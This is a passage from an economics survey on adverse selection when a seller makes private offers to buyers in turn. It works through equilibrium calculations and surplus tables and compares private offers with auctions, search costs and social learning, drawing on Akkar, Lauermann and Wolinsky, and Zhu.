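For the optimistic half, Akkar uses the conclusive signal mentioned earlier, which a High asset produces with probability 0.75 and a Low asset never produces. With ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, buyers in the most selective equilibrium accept only if they receive this signal. A Low asset therefore never sells, and a High asset sells with probability 1 − 0.25^n, the chance that at least one of the n buyers would receive the signal. Surplus is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25^n), which is 0.375 with two buyers and above 0.399 with five.

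Richer sets of signals can also include good news that falls short of proof. Surplus can reach its full-information level only if buyers stop acting on such news, and they do as n grows. If every buyer insists on proof, a seller with a Low asset visits all n buyers, while one with a High asset visits only a few on average. With enough buyers, a visit is such strong evidence of a Low asset that no inconclusive signal can outweigh it.

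However, "eventually" in the theorem can mean thousands of buyers. Suppose c is 0.2 and a High asset produces proof 5% of the time, a strong but inconclusive signal 50% of the time and a weak signal otherwise. A Low asset never produces proof and produces the strong signal 0.5% of the time, so the strong signal has a likelihood ratio of 100. By direct calculation, surplus in the most selective equilibrium is 0.395 with ten buyers. It is only 0.301 with a thousand buyers, because some buyer gets the strong signal for nearly every Low asset. Insisting on proof becomes an equilibrium only once there are 8,000 buyers, and surplus then jumps to 0.400. Someone who studied this market with any number of buyers between a hundred and a few thousand would reasonably conclude that the pessimists were right.

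Even when proof is available, buyers may settle on a worse equilibrium. Take the example with proof three times in four. If a visit carries no bad news, a buyer without proof has odds of 1/4, just enough to justify paying 0.2. Every buyer accepting every offer is therefore an equilibrium for any number of buyers, and surplus stays at 0.3. The exact tie is again inessential, since at c = 0.1 with three or more buyers, both this equilibrium and the one in which buyers insist on proof exist without relying on indifference.

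The theorem focuses on the most selective equilibrium, which makes its negative result stronger and its positive result weaker. If even that equilibrium approaches the no-information benchmark, every other equilibrium must too. But if it approaches full information, buyers may still play a different one.

### Why the auction keeps some of the surplus

In the large auction worked out earlier, where the signals' top likelihood ratio is also 4, surplus settled at about 0.33 for c = 0.2 and 0.06 for c = 0.6. Private offers give 0.30 and 0. The auction yields more surplus in both cases, even though neither market pools the signals.

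Suppose that buyers in the private market could commit to accepting only some of the time when they get a good signal, at whatever rate maximises total surplus. With c = 0.2 and very many buyers, an average of 3.7 buyers would be willing to buy a High asset at that rate, and 0.92 a Low one. High assets would then sell 97.5% of the time and Low ones 60%, giving a surplus of 0.33. With c = 0.6, the surplus would be 0.06. The auction gives exactly the same figures because its asset sells if the highest signal exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to at least one buyer exceeding it, the condition for a sale under the commitment.

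The loss comes from how strong a signal each buyer requires before she accepts, and visiting buyers one at a time need not cause a loss in itself. A bidder in an auction asks what the asset is worth if nobody has a better signal than hers. A buyer who receives a visit considers only the refusals that probably came before her and ignores the buyers the seller would have tried next. She therefore accepts on too weak a signal, but no buyer gains by being stricter alone, since she would give up a purchase that is profitable to her on average.

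### Signals on a continuous scale

Akkar assumes finitely many possible signals, which means that good news is either bounded or conclusive. Readings on a continuous scale allow good news that is arbitrarily strong and never conclusive, like the bell-curve readings in the earlier sections. The visit formula still applies, and a buyer whose reading lies exactly at the cutoff has

odds = prior odds × h × (probability that a High asset sells) / (probability that a Low one does).

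Here h is the likelihood ratio of a reading exactly at the cutoff, divided by the likelihood ratio of a reading known only to be above the cutoff. The value of h never exceeds 1.

With bounded good news, both of these likelihood ratios approach ℓ as the cutoff rises to the top of the scale, so h tends to 1 and the pessimistic half of the theorem still holds. With bell-curve noise, h also tends to 1, because very high readings become rare so quickly that most readings above a high cutoff are only just above it. At c = 0.6, the buyer at the cutoff must have odds of 1.5. High assets almost always sell, so the chance that a Low asset sells must approach two-thirds, where surplus is zero. Surplus falls slowly and, by calculation, is about 0.05 with a thousand buyers and about 0.04 with a million, out of a possible 0.2. A sealed-bid auction with the same readings would eventually reveal the quality.

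Markets do better if extreme readings are less rare. Suppose that whenever a fraction u of Low assets exceed a given reading, a fraction √u of High assets exceed it. A High asset then exceeds the top 1% cutoff for Low assets 10% of the time, and the one-in-a-million cutoff one time in a thousand, and h is 1/2 at every cutoff. At c = 0.6 and with many buyers, High assets sell almost always, Low assets sell a third of the time, and surplus is 0.1, halfway between the two benchmarks. So with continuous signals, the outcome can fall between the theorem's two cases of full information and no information.

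Lauermann and Wolinsky reached a similar view from a model with continuous signals and a small cost for each visit. In their model, prices reveal the truth as that cost vanishes only if good news is unbounded and the strongest signals are common enough, which is a condition on the thickness of the tail. Otherwise the two types may trade at the same price or at prices that only partly separate them. Akkar suggests that the search cost makes their condition more demanding. But the tail also matters in the calculations above, where visits are free, so much of the difference probably comes from the continuous signals.

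### Identical buyers and a fixed price

The theorem also assumes that all buyers follow the same rule. In the running case at c = 0.2, surplus would instead stay at 0.348 if three buyers accepted good signals and everyone else always refused. But the buyers assigned to refuse would not keep to this arrangement. If one of them saw a good signal, she would know that at most three buyers who accept good signals had seen the asset before her. Her odds would be about 1.7, far above the threshold of 1/4, so she would buy.

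A seller who controls the order of visits can keep surplus from changing as more buyers are added, which the buyers can't do themselves. In Zhu's model, the seller commits to visiting a favoured group first and the remaining buyers only if the whole group refuses. In the running case with a favoured group of three, an outsider who is visited knows that all three have refused. Even a good signal leaves her odds at 1/16, so she refuses too, and surplus stays at 0.348 however many outsiders there are. In Zhu's terms, the arrangement concentrates adverse selection on the outsiders without removing it. Zhu takes the seller's commitment as given and does not model how he would convince buyers of it.

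Buyers in the basic model can only accept or reject the price c. One might object that a buyer with a good signal would bid more if she could, and that her bid would carry information. Akkar addresses this objection by extending the model to let each buyer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at any price. The seller, who now has a private signal of his own, either accepts or tries the next buyer.

A buyer offers more than c only to stop the seller from leaving in search of a better offer. Let V be the largest gain above c that any seller, at any stage of his round, could expect from continuing to search. Every seller would accept c + V immediately, so no buyer offers more than that. A seller who expects to gain V by continuing must therefore be certain that the next buyer will offer c + V. If V is positive, this requires buyers to offer c + V after every signal that at least one of the two qualities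 can produce.

In the running case both qualities can produce both signals, so a positive V would require a buyer to pay more than 0.2 even after a bad signal, when she values the asset at 0.2 or less. V is therefore zero, and buyers offer either c or nothing. Other signals and reservation prices allow a positive V, but Akkar finds that in those cases the same assets sell as in some equilibrium where nobody offers more than c. The higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, so letting buyers name their prices does not change the attainable levels of surplus.

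Akkar's seller cannot go back to a buyer he has turned down, but he might not gain much if he could. In a separate model, where buyers differ in how much they privately value the asset, Zhu finds that a returning seller gets a worse quote because his return reveals that the other offers were poor. Letting the informed side set the price doesn't ensure that prices reveal the asset's value either. Lauermann and Wolinsky's informed customers propose their own prices, but when good news is bounded, customers who are cheap to serve end up paying the same as those who are expensive to serve as search costs vanish.

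The outcome does depend on the assumption that a seller with a High asset and one with a Low asset want the same price. Zhu's seller knows the asset's quality and is in distress, so he values the asset at only a fraction of its value to buyers, and a sale would always be efficient. In Zhu's numerical example, the asset is worth 1 or 0.5 to buyers with equal probability, and the seller values it at 80% of that. A seller with a High asset therefore needs at least 0.8, but the average value of an asset to buyers is only 0.75.

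Zhu derives the same visit formula and finds that the value a buyer with a good signal places on the asset falls toward 0.75 as the number of buyers grows. Her valuation drops below 0.8 with more than two buyers if signals are right 70% of the time, and with more than ten if they are right 90% of the time. Below that level, no buyer will pay what the owner of a High asset needs, so only Low assets can sell, although everyone would gain if both sold.

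## How the prior and the reservation price decide what trade reveals

In a large market of private offers with bounded good news, surplus ends up at the no-information benchmark whatever the price, but an onlooker who sees whether the asset sold may still learn something about it. Akkar distinguishes three outcomes. Which one occurs depends on the prior, ρ, and on the highest probability of High that a buyer could reach from the prior with a single signal, which has odds of ℓ × ρ/(1 − ρ). In the running case, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8.

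| Reservation price | Does the asset sell? | Probability of High after a sale | Probability of High after no sale | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Almost always | 0.5 | Near 0, but this almost never happens | 0.5 − c |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | Sometimes | Exactly c | Between 0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | Never | No sales | 0.5 | 0 |

When the reservation price is above 0.8, a buyer with a good signal would refuse even if she knew that the seller had come to her first. So nobody buys, whatever the asset's quality, and an onlooker learns nothing about it.

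The same verdicts and price can lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on the prior. Suppose the seller's reservation price is 0.6. If High and Low are equally likely, the asset sometimes sells. If the prior probability of High is 0.7, it almost always sells. If the prior is 0.2, a good verdict raises the probability of High only to 0.5, so the asset never sells.

### When the price is below the prior

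At c = 0.2, surplus peaks with two or three buyers and then falls towards 0.300, as calculated earlier. Buyers accept after a good verdict however many rivals they have, because their odds never fall below 1 and a price of 0.2 requires odds of only 1/4.

If ten buyers accept only after good verdicts and all ten refuse, the asset is almost certainly Low, with the odds of High at about one in a million. But ten buyers leave an asset unsold only 5% of the time, and fifty do so about once in 140,000 cases. As the market grows, failures to sell become too rare to help an onlooker much. Someone who guesses High after a sale and Low otherwise is wrong 20% of the time with one or two buyers, 45% with ten and almost 50% with fifty.

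### When the price is above the prior

At c = 0.6, adding buyers does harm starting with the second, because an asset that only the second buyer would accept has odds of 1, below the 1.5 that this price requires. This table shows the calculated equilibrium for each number of buyers.

| Buyers | Chance of accepting after a good verdict | High asset sells | Low asset sells | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
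| 1 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.998 | 0.590 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.000 | 0.666 | 0 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.995 | 0.663 | 0 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.988 | 0.659 | 0 |
| Limit | Tends to 0 | 0.986 | 0.657 | 0 |

The change at five buyers comes from a simple comparison. With four buyers, one who accepts has odds of 1.69 and makes a profit on average. If five buyers all accepted after good verdicts, the odds would be

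(1 − 0.2⁵) / (1 − 0.8⁵) = 1.487,

which is just under 1.5, so they would lose money on average. But they can't all refuse either. If nobody ever bought, the seller would visit every buyer whatever the quality, and a visit would carry no bad news. A buyer with a good verdict would then have odds of 4 and would want to buy.

The equilibrium lies between these extremes, at the acceptance rate that keeps the odds at 1.5 and surplus at zero. Akkar shows that only one rate does this, because a visit is a worse sign about the asset's value when other buyers accept more readily.

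With the finer signal used earlier for auctions, which also has an ℓ of 4, buyers would raise their cutoff for accepting instead of randomizing, and the chances of a sale in a very large market would be the same.

To find those chances, let τ be the average number of buyers who would accept a Low asset if the seller visited all of them. For a High asset the number is 4τ, because a good verdict is four times as likely. When there are very many buyers and each rarely accepts, the chance that none would accept is e^(−τ) for a Low asset and e^(−4τ) for a High one. Buyers therefore break even when

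(1 − e^(−4τ)) / (1 − e^(−τ)) = 1.5.

With x = e^(−τ), the left side equals 1 + x + x² + x³, so x + x² + x³ = 0.5 and x ≈ 0.3425. A Low asset sells with probability 1 − x, or 0.657, and a High one with probability 1 − x⁴, or 0.986. On average, 1.07 buyers would accept a Low asset and 4.29 a High one.

The probability that a sold asset is High must here equal the price, 0.6, however accurate the signals are. Their accuracy affects only how often each kind of asset sells and what a failure to sell reveals.

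Replacing 1.5 with c/(1 − c) gives the outcome for other reservation prices c between 0.5 and 0.8. At c = 0.7, High assets sell 83% of the time and Low assets 35%. At c = 0.75, they sell 57% and 19% of the time, and both rates fall to zero as c approaches 0.8. Surplus is zero at every price in this range.

At c = 0.6, Akkar reports slightly lower chances of a sale, 0.95 and 0.63. These figures, and his report that surplus is zero with more than three buyers, fit signals that are right with probability 0.75, not the 0.8 he states. At 0.75, ℓ is 3, the break-even condition becomes 1 + x + x² = 1.5, and the chances of a sale are 0.951 and 0.634. Surplus is then 0.075 with one buyer, 0.056 with two, 0.023 with three and zero with four or more. With fifty buyers, the largest market Akkar plots, the probability of High after no sale is 0.110, and he reports 0.11. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion,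 since a sold asset is High with probability 0.6 in either case.

### Why the buyers gain nothing from what trade reveals

Information is valuable to a buyer only if it leads her to a better decision. A buyer with no signal would refuse to pay 0.6, and learning that the asset sold would raise her estimate of its value just enough to make her indifferent between buying and refusing. Competition among buyers keeps the estimate at that level. If a sale raised it further, more buyers with good signals would accept, and more Low assets would sell until the advantage was gone.

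Someone facing a different price could profit from the same news. Suppose an onlooker can buy a separate claim to the asset's value for 0.4. If she buys without news, she gains 0.1 on average. If she buys only after seeing a sale at 0.6, she buys 82% of the time and gains 0.2 each time, for an average of 0.164.

Trade can reveal quite a lot when surplus is zero. By calculation, the most revealing price in the running case is about 0.69. At that price, an onlooker who guesses High after a sale and Low after no sale is wrong 26% of the time, no worse than guessing from the winning bid in the large auction described earlier. At c = 0.2, surplus is 0.3 but a sale reveals nothing. Surplus is therefore a poor guide to how much an onlooker could learn from the market.

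Akkar presents partly informative trade as a possibility that earlier work on search left out. In the model where a customer who needs either a cheap or an expensive repair looks for a provider, every deal is efficient, so the expected gain from trade is never negative. A large market of that kind reveals either everything or nothing, except in special cases. Trade can be partly informative when the model allows the asset to be worth less than its price on average.

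### Selling the same asset by auction

An auction with the same verdicts and a reserve price equal to c does better. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, derive the distribution of the winning bid in a very large first-price auction with bounded signals. Their model lets the number of bidders depend on the asset's quality, and the ordinary auction is the case where it doesn't. For the running case, their formula implies that the winning bid is below p with probability

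[p / (4(1 − p))]^(1/3)

if the asset is Low, and with the fourth power of that probability if it is High, for any p up to 0.8. The formula covers signals that take only two values. Bidders with good verdicts then spread out their bids, which avoids ties at the top.

Lauermann and Wolinsky have no reserve price in their auction, but adding one at c only prevents the sales whose winning bid would have been below c. In terms of t, the scaled distance between the highest signal and the top of the range, the marginal bidder satisfies

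4e^(−3t) = c/(1 − c).

At c = 0.6, t is 0.327. The asset sells with probability 1 − e^(−4t), or 0.73, if it is High, and 1 − e^(−t), or 0.28, if it is Low. Surplus is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.73 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.062.

At c = 0.2, the same steps give a surplus of 0.330.

When the seller's reservation price is 0.6, private offers sell 98.6% of High assets, compared with 73% in the auction, but they also sell 66% of Low assets, compared with 28%. A sale in the auction raises the probability of High to 0.72, well above the reservation price. The auction price adds more information, because in the limit it equals the probability of High given the winning bid. An asset that sells for 0.75 has a 75% chance of being High, whereas private sales always take place at 0.6.

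The auction's gain goes almost entirely to the seller, who receives 0.72 on average when he sells. Under private offers he gets only 0.6.

### Why the bidder is more careful than the buyer

A bidder allows for the evidence of every rival, while a buyer who is visited privately allows only for the refusals that probably came before her. The difference can be large.

Suppose there are five buyers and each accepts after every good verdict. A buyer who is visited and gets a good verdict then has odds of 1.49 that the asset is High. If she knew that the other four had refused, her odds would be 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1/64. Few sellers reach the fifth buyer, but the extra Low assets sold when a fifth buyer joins the market come from those sellers.

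The same two-valued verdicts allow a direct comparison of the auction and the private market when there are few buyers. In the auction at c = 0.6, even two bidders cannot both bid after every good verdict in equilibrium. If they did, the one who offered the reserve price would win only when the other had a bad verdict, and her odds would be 1. So each stays out after about 14% of good verdicts. In the private market, buyers hold back only when there are five of them. The table gives the calculated surplus, using the most selective equilibrium for private offers.

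| Buyers | Private offers, c = 0.2 | Auction, c = 0.2 | Private offers, c = 0.6 | Auction, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.023 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Limit | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0 | 0.062 |

Surplus in the auction also falls as bidders join, though it levels off well above the no-information benchmark. At c = 0.6, two bidders could match the surplus of 0.100 from a single bidder if one of them agreed to stay out. They can't coordinate on which one, so each decides at random whether to bid, and sometimes both bid or neither does. Akkar makes the general point that an extra bidder can lower surplus in an auction too, because the winner's curse is worse with more bidders.

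A buyer in the private market can't reduce adverse selection by paying more. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2016) explain why in *A Common Value Auction with State Dependent Participation*, an earlier version of their auction paper. In an ordinary auction, winning with a low bid is worse news about the asset's value than winning with a high one. A bidder with a promising signal can therefore escape some of the adverse selection by bidding more, which puts her information into the price. When the seller searches for buyers one at a time, buyers don't bid against each other, so a buyer's information affects the outcome only through her decision to accept or refuse.

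People approached in sequence don't necessarily reason as these buyers do. Akkar describes a model by Chen, Ekmekci and Lauermann in which an organiser contacts voters one after another, looking for one who will veto a reform. Every voter cares whether the reform passes, whoever stops it, so each decides as if she were the last person who could veto it. Akkar's buyers care only about their own purchases, so they have no reason to consider the losses from other people's mistakes. The voting model reaches the full-information benchmark as the number of voters grows, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of shared interests. The organiser also knows the truth and pays for each contact, so he keeps looking when a veto is the right outcome and stops early when it isn't.

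### What stronger signals would change

Lauermann and Wolinsky prove that the winning bid in a large auction becomes more informative as ℓ rises, meaning it is at least as useful for any decision. Surplus also rises with ℓ. At c = 0.6, full information would give a surplus of 0.2, and the calculated surplus in a very large auction is 0.062 if ℓ is 4, 0.119 if ℓ is 10 and 0.185 if ℓ is 100. Under private offers, surplus is zero for any finite ℓ once the market is large enough.

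But if the signals are good, the market may need to be very large before surplus reaches zero. When ℓ is 100, a good-or-bad verdict is right about 99% of the time. Surplus under private offers is then still 0.17 with ten buyers, and it reaches zero only when there are 111.

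## What a buyer can infer from being offered the asset

The conclusion that a private visit is bad news for the buyer has so far rested on the assumptions that visits cost the seller nothing, that the buyer can't see earlier refusals, and that she cares only about her own purchase. Other models drop one or more of these assumptions, and in some of them trading reveals much of what the buyers know.

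### When the seller pays for every visit

Asher Wolinsky's 1990 article, *Information Revelation in a Market with Pairwise Meetings*, raised the question for a market in which buyers and sellers search for one another and trade in pairs. According to Lauermann and Wolinsky's later summary, trade doesn't fully reveal the information even when search costs are almost zero, at least if signals and actions can each take only two values.

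In their own model only one side searches. A customer with a cheap or an expensive repair job looks for a provider, but they point out that the roles can be swapped, as they are here. The seller knows whether his asset is High, worth 1 to every buyer, or Low, worth 0. He can visit as many buyers as he likes, at a cost s per visit. At each visit, the buyer gets a signal on a continuous scale, which the seller also sees, and the seller names a price. The buyer accepts or refuses without knowing how many others he has tried. The seller would rather sell at any price than keep the asset, so every sale is efficient, and the owner of a Low asset can always sell at once for 0.

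With unlimited buyers, a seller's chance of reaching any particular one is proportional to the number of visits he makes. If n_H and n_L are the average numbers of visits for the two qualities, a buyer's odds after a visit and a signal are

odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the signal × (n_H / n_L).

The owner of a High asset waits for a buyer whose signal exceeds some cutoff, because that buyer will pay more. As s falls, waiting costs less and the cutoff rises towards the highest possible signal. The effect on prices depends on whether the owner of a Low asset also finds it worthwhile to wait for such signals.

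If good news is bounded, the owner of a Low asset also searches for a buyer with a top signal. When ℓ is 4, he needs at most about four times as many visits to find one as the owner of a High asset does. If a visit costs 0.00001 and the High owner makes 100 visits, the High owner spends 0.001, and the Low owner can get the same price by spending about 0.004. If that price were close to 1, the Low owner would search rather than accept 0. His extra visits lower n_H/n_L to 1/4, which exactly cancels the likelihood ratio of 4. Every asset sells and buyers break even, so in the limit both qualities sell for the prior, 0.5.

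If good news is unbounded, the owner of a Low asset has to search many times longer, but this may not deter him, because each visit is also getting cheaper. Lauermann and Wolinsky show that the outcome depends on a number they call λ. Among the signals above a high cutoff that a High asset might produce, the likelihood ratio exceeds the ratio at the cutoff by some average amount, and λ is the limit of this average as the cutoff rises to the top of the scale. It measures how much the owner of a High asset gains by waiting for a better signal. The larger λ is, the rarer the signals he holds out for, and the more expensive it is to imitate him. With bounded good news, λ is 0.

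In one of their examples, the strength t of a High asset's signal follows an exponential distribution with rate 1 above some starting point, and a signal of strength t has likelihood ratio t^α/μ. If α is 1, signals above any cutoff exceed it by 1 on average, so their average likelihood ratio exceeds the ratio at the cutoff by 1/μ, and λ is 1/μ. If α is above 1, λ is infinite and prices reveal the quality. If α is below 1, λ is 0 and both qualities sell at the same price. A large sealed-bid auction would reveal the quality for every positive α, because good news is then unbounded.

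In between, prices partly reveal whether the asset is High or Low. When λ exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), a High asset sells for 1 − 1/λ on average and a Low one for ρ/((1 − ρ)λ). This table applies these formulas to even prior odds, where the threshold for λ is 2.

| λ | Average price of a High asset | Average price of a Low asset | What the owner of a Low asset spends on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
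| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At λ = 4, a third of the owners of Low assets imitate the owners of High ones. They sell for 0.75 but spend 0.75 on average to get that price, so they are no better off than the other owners of Low assets, who settle for 0. The owner of a High asset spends almost nothing in every row.

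Visits are the only waste in this model, so surplus is highest when signals are either very weak or very strong. Better signals can therefore lower surplus, and so can cheaper visits. In another of their examples, where λ is 1, every seller trades with the first buyer when visits have a moderate cost. As the cost approaches zero, owners of Low assets start searching, and the average waste approaches 0.125, given even prior odds. For some signals of this type, the average waste is less than half as large when a visit costs 0.05 as when it costs almost nothing.

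Auster, Gottardi and Wolthoff (2025), in *Simultaneous Search and Adverse Selection*, find a related effect when informed traders can contact several partners at once. Easier contact helps traders find each other but makes it harder to tell the types apart, so welfare can fall.

### Why cheap visits differ from many bidders

Lowering the cost of a visit and adding bidders to an auction both give the seller access to more buyers' signals. Lauermann and Wolinsky explain why the two changes have different effects by comparing how much bad news a buyer with a strong signal has to allow for in each case.

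If a bidder's signal gives her at least a one-in-ten chance of winning when the asset is High, learning that she has won divides her odds that it is High by at most 10, because her chance of winning when it is Low can't exceed 1. If good news is unbounded, the likelihood ratio of such a bidder's signal grows without limit as the number of bidders grows, so it eventually outweighs the winner's curse.

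When the seller searches, there is no such floor. If owners of both qualities wait for the same signals, n_H/n_L falls as fast as the likelihood ratio at the cutoff rises, and the buyer's odds stay near the prior however strong her signal is.

Still, a cost per visit is sometimes better than no cost. With the bell-curve readings used earlier, the likelihood ratio e^(x − 1/2) rises so steeply that λ is infinite, and prices reveal the quality as the cost vanishes. Lauermann and Wolinsky sketch a version in which the seller can stop searching and keep the asset, and selling a Low asset destroys value. For a reservation price of 0.2, their argument implies that surplus then approaches the full-information level of 0.4, because owners of Low assets hardly search.

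If visits are free, every asset sells in a large market with the same readings, for a calculated surplus of 0.3. A cost per visit that is negligible for the owner of a High asset deters the owner of a Low one, who would need vastly more visits to sell. Akkar describes costly search as a further obstacle to revealing the value, but with these readings it helps reveal it.

The results depend on which equilibrium one selects. The informed seller names the price, so buyers can draw almost any inference from an unexpected offer. When the cost is small, the model has equilibria for every λ in which prices reveal quality almost perfectly. In these equilibria, a buyer refuses some prices that would suit sellers of both qualities and leave her a profit, because the offer itself makes her suspect that the asset is Low.

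Lauermann and Wolinsky set such equilibria aside as artificial. They get the same limit prices if two buyers see the same signal and compete for the asset. The limits are also the same in their 2012 conference slides, where the price is drawn at random, so nobody can infer anything from the seller's choice of offer. Three different ways of setting the price therefore give the same limits, though I would not call the selection of equilibria harmless.

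Rhodes (2012), in *Comments on “Search with Adverse Selection” by Stephan Lauermann and Asher Wolinsky*, raised a different objection. He asked whether the owner of a High asset should commit to an auction, if he can. Buyers would then infer that anyone who approached them one at a time had a Low asset. The sequential market therefore matters most where sellers can't make such a commitment, perhaps because nobody can check how many buyers they have contacted.

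### What a returning seller reveals

A buyer can also learn about the seller's other options from a visit. In Zhu's first model, everyone knows the asset's quality, but each trader has a private value for it, which is low, medium or high. The seller visits two buyers in random order and may return to one whose offer he rejected. When he first visits a buyer, she doesn't know whether he has already seen her rival.

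Suppose the three levels are equally likely, a seller's values are 0, 0.4 and 1, buyers' values are twice as high, and each period of delay reduces the gains by a fifth. By Zhu's formula, a buyer with a medium value first bids 0.48. A seller with a low value accepts. A seller with a medium value moves on, hoping that the other buyer has a high value and will bid 1. If the other buyer has a low value, the seller returns, and the first buyer bids only 0.40. No other combination of values brings a seller back in this equilibrium, so the first buyer can infer from his return that the other buyer has a low value.

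Bids also depend on what buyers know about the order of visits. If the first buyer knows she is first, she bids 0.58, just enough to stop a seller with a medium value from leaving. If both buyers know the order, the second knows that a rival with a high value would already have bought, so if her own value is medium she bids no more than 0.40. The seller then has less to gain by leaving the first buyer, who can bid less too. Zhu concludes that sellers do best by choosing the order at random and hiding it.

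Zhu's second model has the uncertain quality and distressed seller described earlier. Buyers with good signals bid the lowest price the owner of a High asset will accept, and the others bid the value of a Low asset. The owner of a Low asset looks for the higher bid and accepts the lower one only after every buyer has refused to pay the higher price.

In the numerical example, the asset is worth 1 or 0.5, and the owner of a High asset needs 0.8 to sell. Zhu concludes that once there are too many buyers, nobody pays 0.8 and High assets go unsold. This is too strong because, as in the running case at c = 0.6, buyers can't all refuse to bid 0.8. If they did, a visit would not be bad news. With signals that are right with probability 0.8, a buyer with a good signal would then value the asset at 0.9 and could profit by bidding 0.8.

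The argument does rule out all buyers with good signals bidding 0.8. They can bid it some of the time, just often enough that 60% of the assets they buy at that price are High, so that those assets are worth 0.8 on average. This is the break-even condition of the running case at c = 0.6, so the same solution applies. In a very large market, 98.6% of High assets sell. Low assets sell for 0.8 about 66% of the time and for 0.5 otherwise.

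When signals are right only 70% of the time, the calculated share of High assets that sell falls to 87%. So the owner of a High asset may fail to sell even though every sale would be efficient, but the market doesn't have to collapse. He is unable to sell at all only if he needs a price higher than a good signal alone could justify. That limit is 0.9 when signals are right 80% of the time.

### When buyers can see the refusals

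If each buyer can see how many others have refused, her problem becomes one of social learning, in which people choose one after another and learn from earlier choices. Akkar notes that the private market is a variant of the classic social learning model. In this variant, a person gets to choose only if everyone before her refused, and nobody knows her place in the queue.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the classic model in 1992. People choose in turn, and each has one signal and sees all earlier choices. Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, signals are right with probability 0.8, each person can buy her own copy for 0.5, and anyone who is indifferent follows her own signal. Once acceptances lead refusals by two, the next person accepts even after a bad signal. Her choice therefore adds nothing to what others know, and everyone after her is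 in the same position. The economists called this an informational cascade. The calculated share of wrong cascades is one in 17, and adding more people never corrects them.

When a single asset is for sale, only a cascade of refusals can form, because an acceptance ends the process. At c = 0.6, the cascade starts with the first refusal. The first buyer buys if her verdict is good. If she refuses, the second buyer knows that the first verdict was bad. Even a good verdict of her own would only bring her odds back to 1, below the 1.5 she needs, so she refuses, and so does every later buyer. The outcome depends only on the first verdict. One High asset in five never sells, and surplus is 0.1 for any number of buyers. If refusals are hidden, surplus is 0 once there are five buyers.

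At c = 0.2, if indifferent buyers refuse, the first two verdicts matter and surplus stays at 0.348. When refusals are hidden, however, surplus gradually falls to 0.300.

Adding buyers never reduces surplus when refusals are visible. A buyer added at the end of the queue doesn't affect those ahead of her, who see only the refusals before their own turn. She is offered the asset only if all of them have refused it, and, knowing this, she buys only if she still expects it to be worth the price.

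Visible refusals don't always produce more surplus than hidden ones. If the reservation price is slightly lower, at 0.19, a buyer who can see that she is first buys even after a bad verdict, because her odds that the asset is good are 1/4 and she needs only 0.235. Every asset then sells, and surplus is 0.310. When refusals are hidden, the more selective equilibrium gives 0.355 with two buyers and 0.320 with ten. Surplus is higher because the first buyer doesn't know she is first and is more cautious. This advantage disappears as the market grows.

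Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that the classic result depends on how strong signals can be. If their strength is bounded, a crowd can settle permanently on the wrong choice. If it is unbounded in both directions, someone eventually gets a signal strong enough to break any mistaken pattern, and the crowd settles on the right choice.

In a sale, unbounded good news guarantees that a High asset eventually finds a buyer, however many have refused it. It doesn't guarantee that a Low asset goes unsold, because an early buyer with a misleading signal may buy it, and then no later buyer can correct her mistake. With normally distributed signals and c = 0.6, the calculated surplus is 0.053 with one buyer and about 0.08 with eight. It levels off below 0.09 as more buyers are added, compared with 0.2 under full information. If buyers couldn't see earlier refusals, the surplus would eventually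 fall to zero.

Helios Herrera and Johannes Hörner studied an intermediate case in *Biased social learning* (2013). In their model, people see who has adopted something but not who has declined, so a quiet period might mean many refusals or few arrivals. They found that learning is still complete exactly when signals are unbounded. In the private sale, buyers can't see the number of refusals either, and they have no adoptions to watch, because the first purchase removes the asset from the market.

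The time a house has spent on the market can stand in for the number of refusals. Curtis Taylor's *Time-on-the-Market as a Sign of Quality* (1999) models buyers who can blame an early failure to sell on either poor quality or too high a price. In the running case, a first refusal at 0.6 divides the odds by 4. A refusal at 0.85 leaves them unchanged, because even a buyer with a good verdict values the asset at only 0.8 and would have refused. A buyer who sees that an asset has been listed for a long time, but not its past prices, can't tell these cases apart.

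Buyers also need a record that the seller can't falsify, because every seller would like each buyer to believe she is the first to be offered the asset. Zhu has to assume explicitly that the seller can't tell both buyers they are first.

### When the people approached want the same outcome

A buyer who refuses out of caution gives up a purchase that may be profitable, and she gains nothing if somebody else makes it. *Fishing for a Veto*, a 2020 working paper by Kailin Chen, Mehmet Ekmekci and Lauermann, studies the search for a veto described earlier, which has no such conflict because all the voters want a veto in one state of the world, α, and want the reform to pass in the other, β. Akkar reports that, with enough voters, the reform is nearly always vetoed in α and passed in β.

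Each voter considers what to do if her decision determines the outcome. If she lets a reform through in α, the organiser will probably find somebody else to veto it, so her mistake does little harm, but if she vetoes in β, her mistake is final. She therefore vetoes only when she has strong evidence, or only some of the time.

Shared aims alone don't explain why the outcome is so good. If the buyers in the running case split all profits equally and the seller still visited them for free, they would behave like the buyers considered earlier who could commit to a rate of acceptance. At c = 0.6, surplus in a very large market would then be 0.062, far below 0.2.

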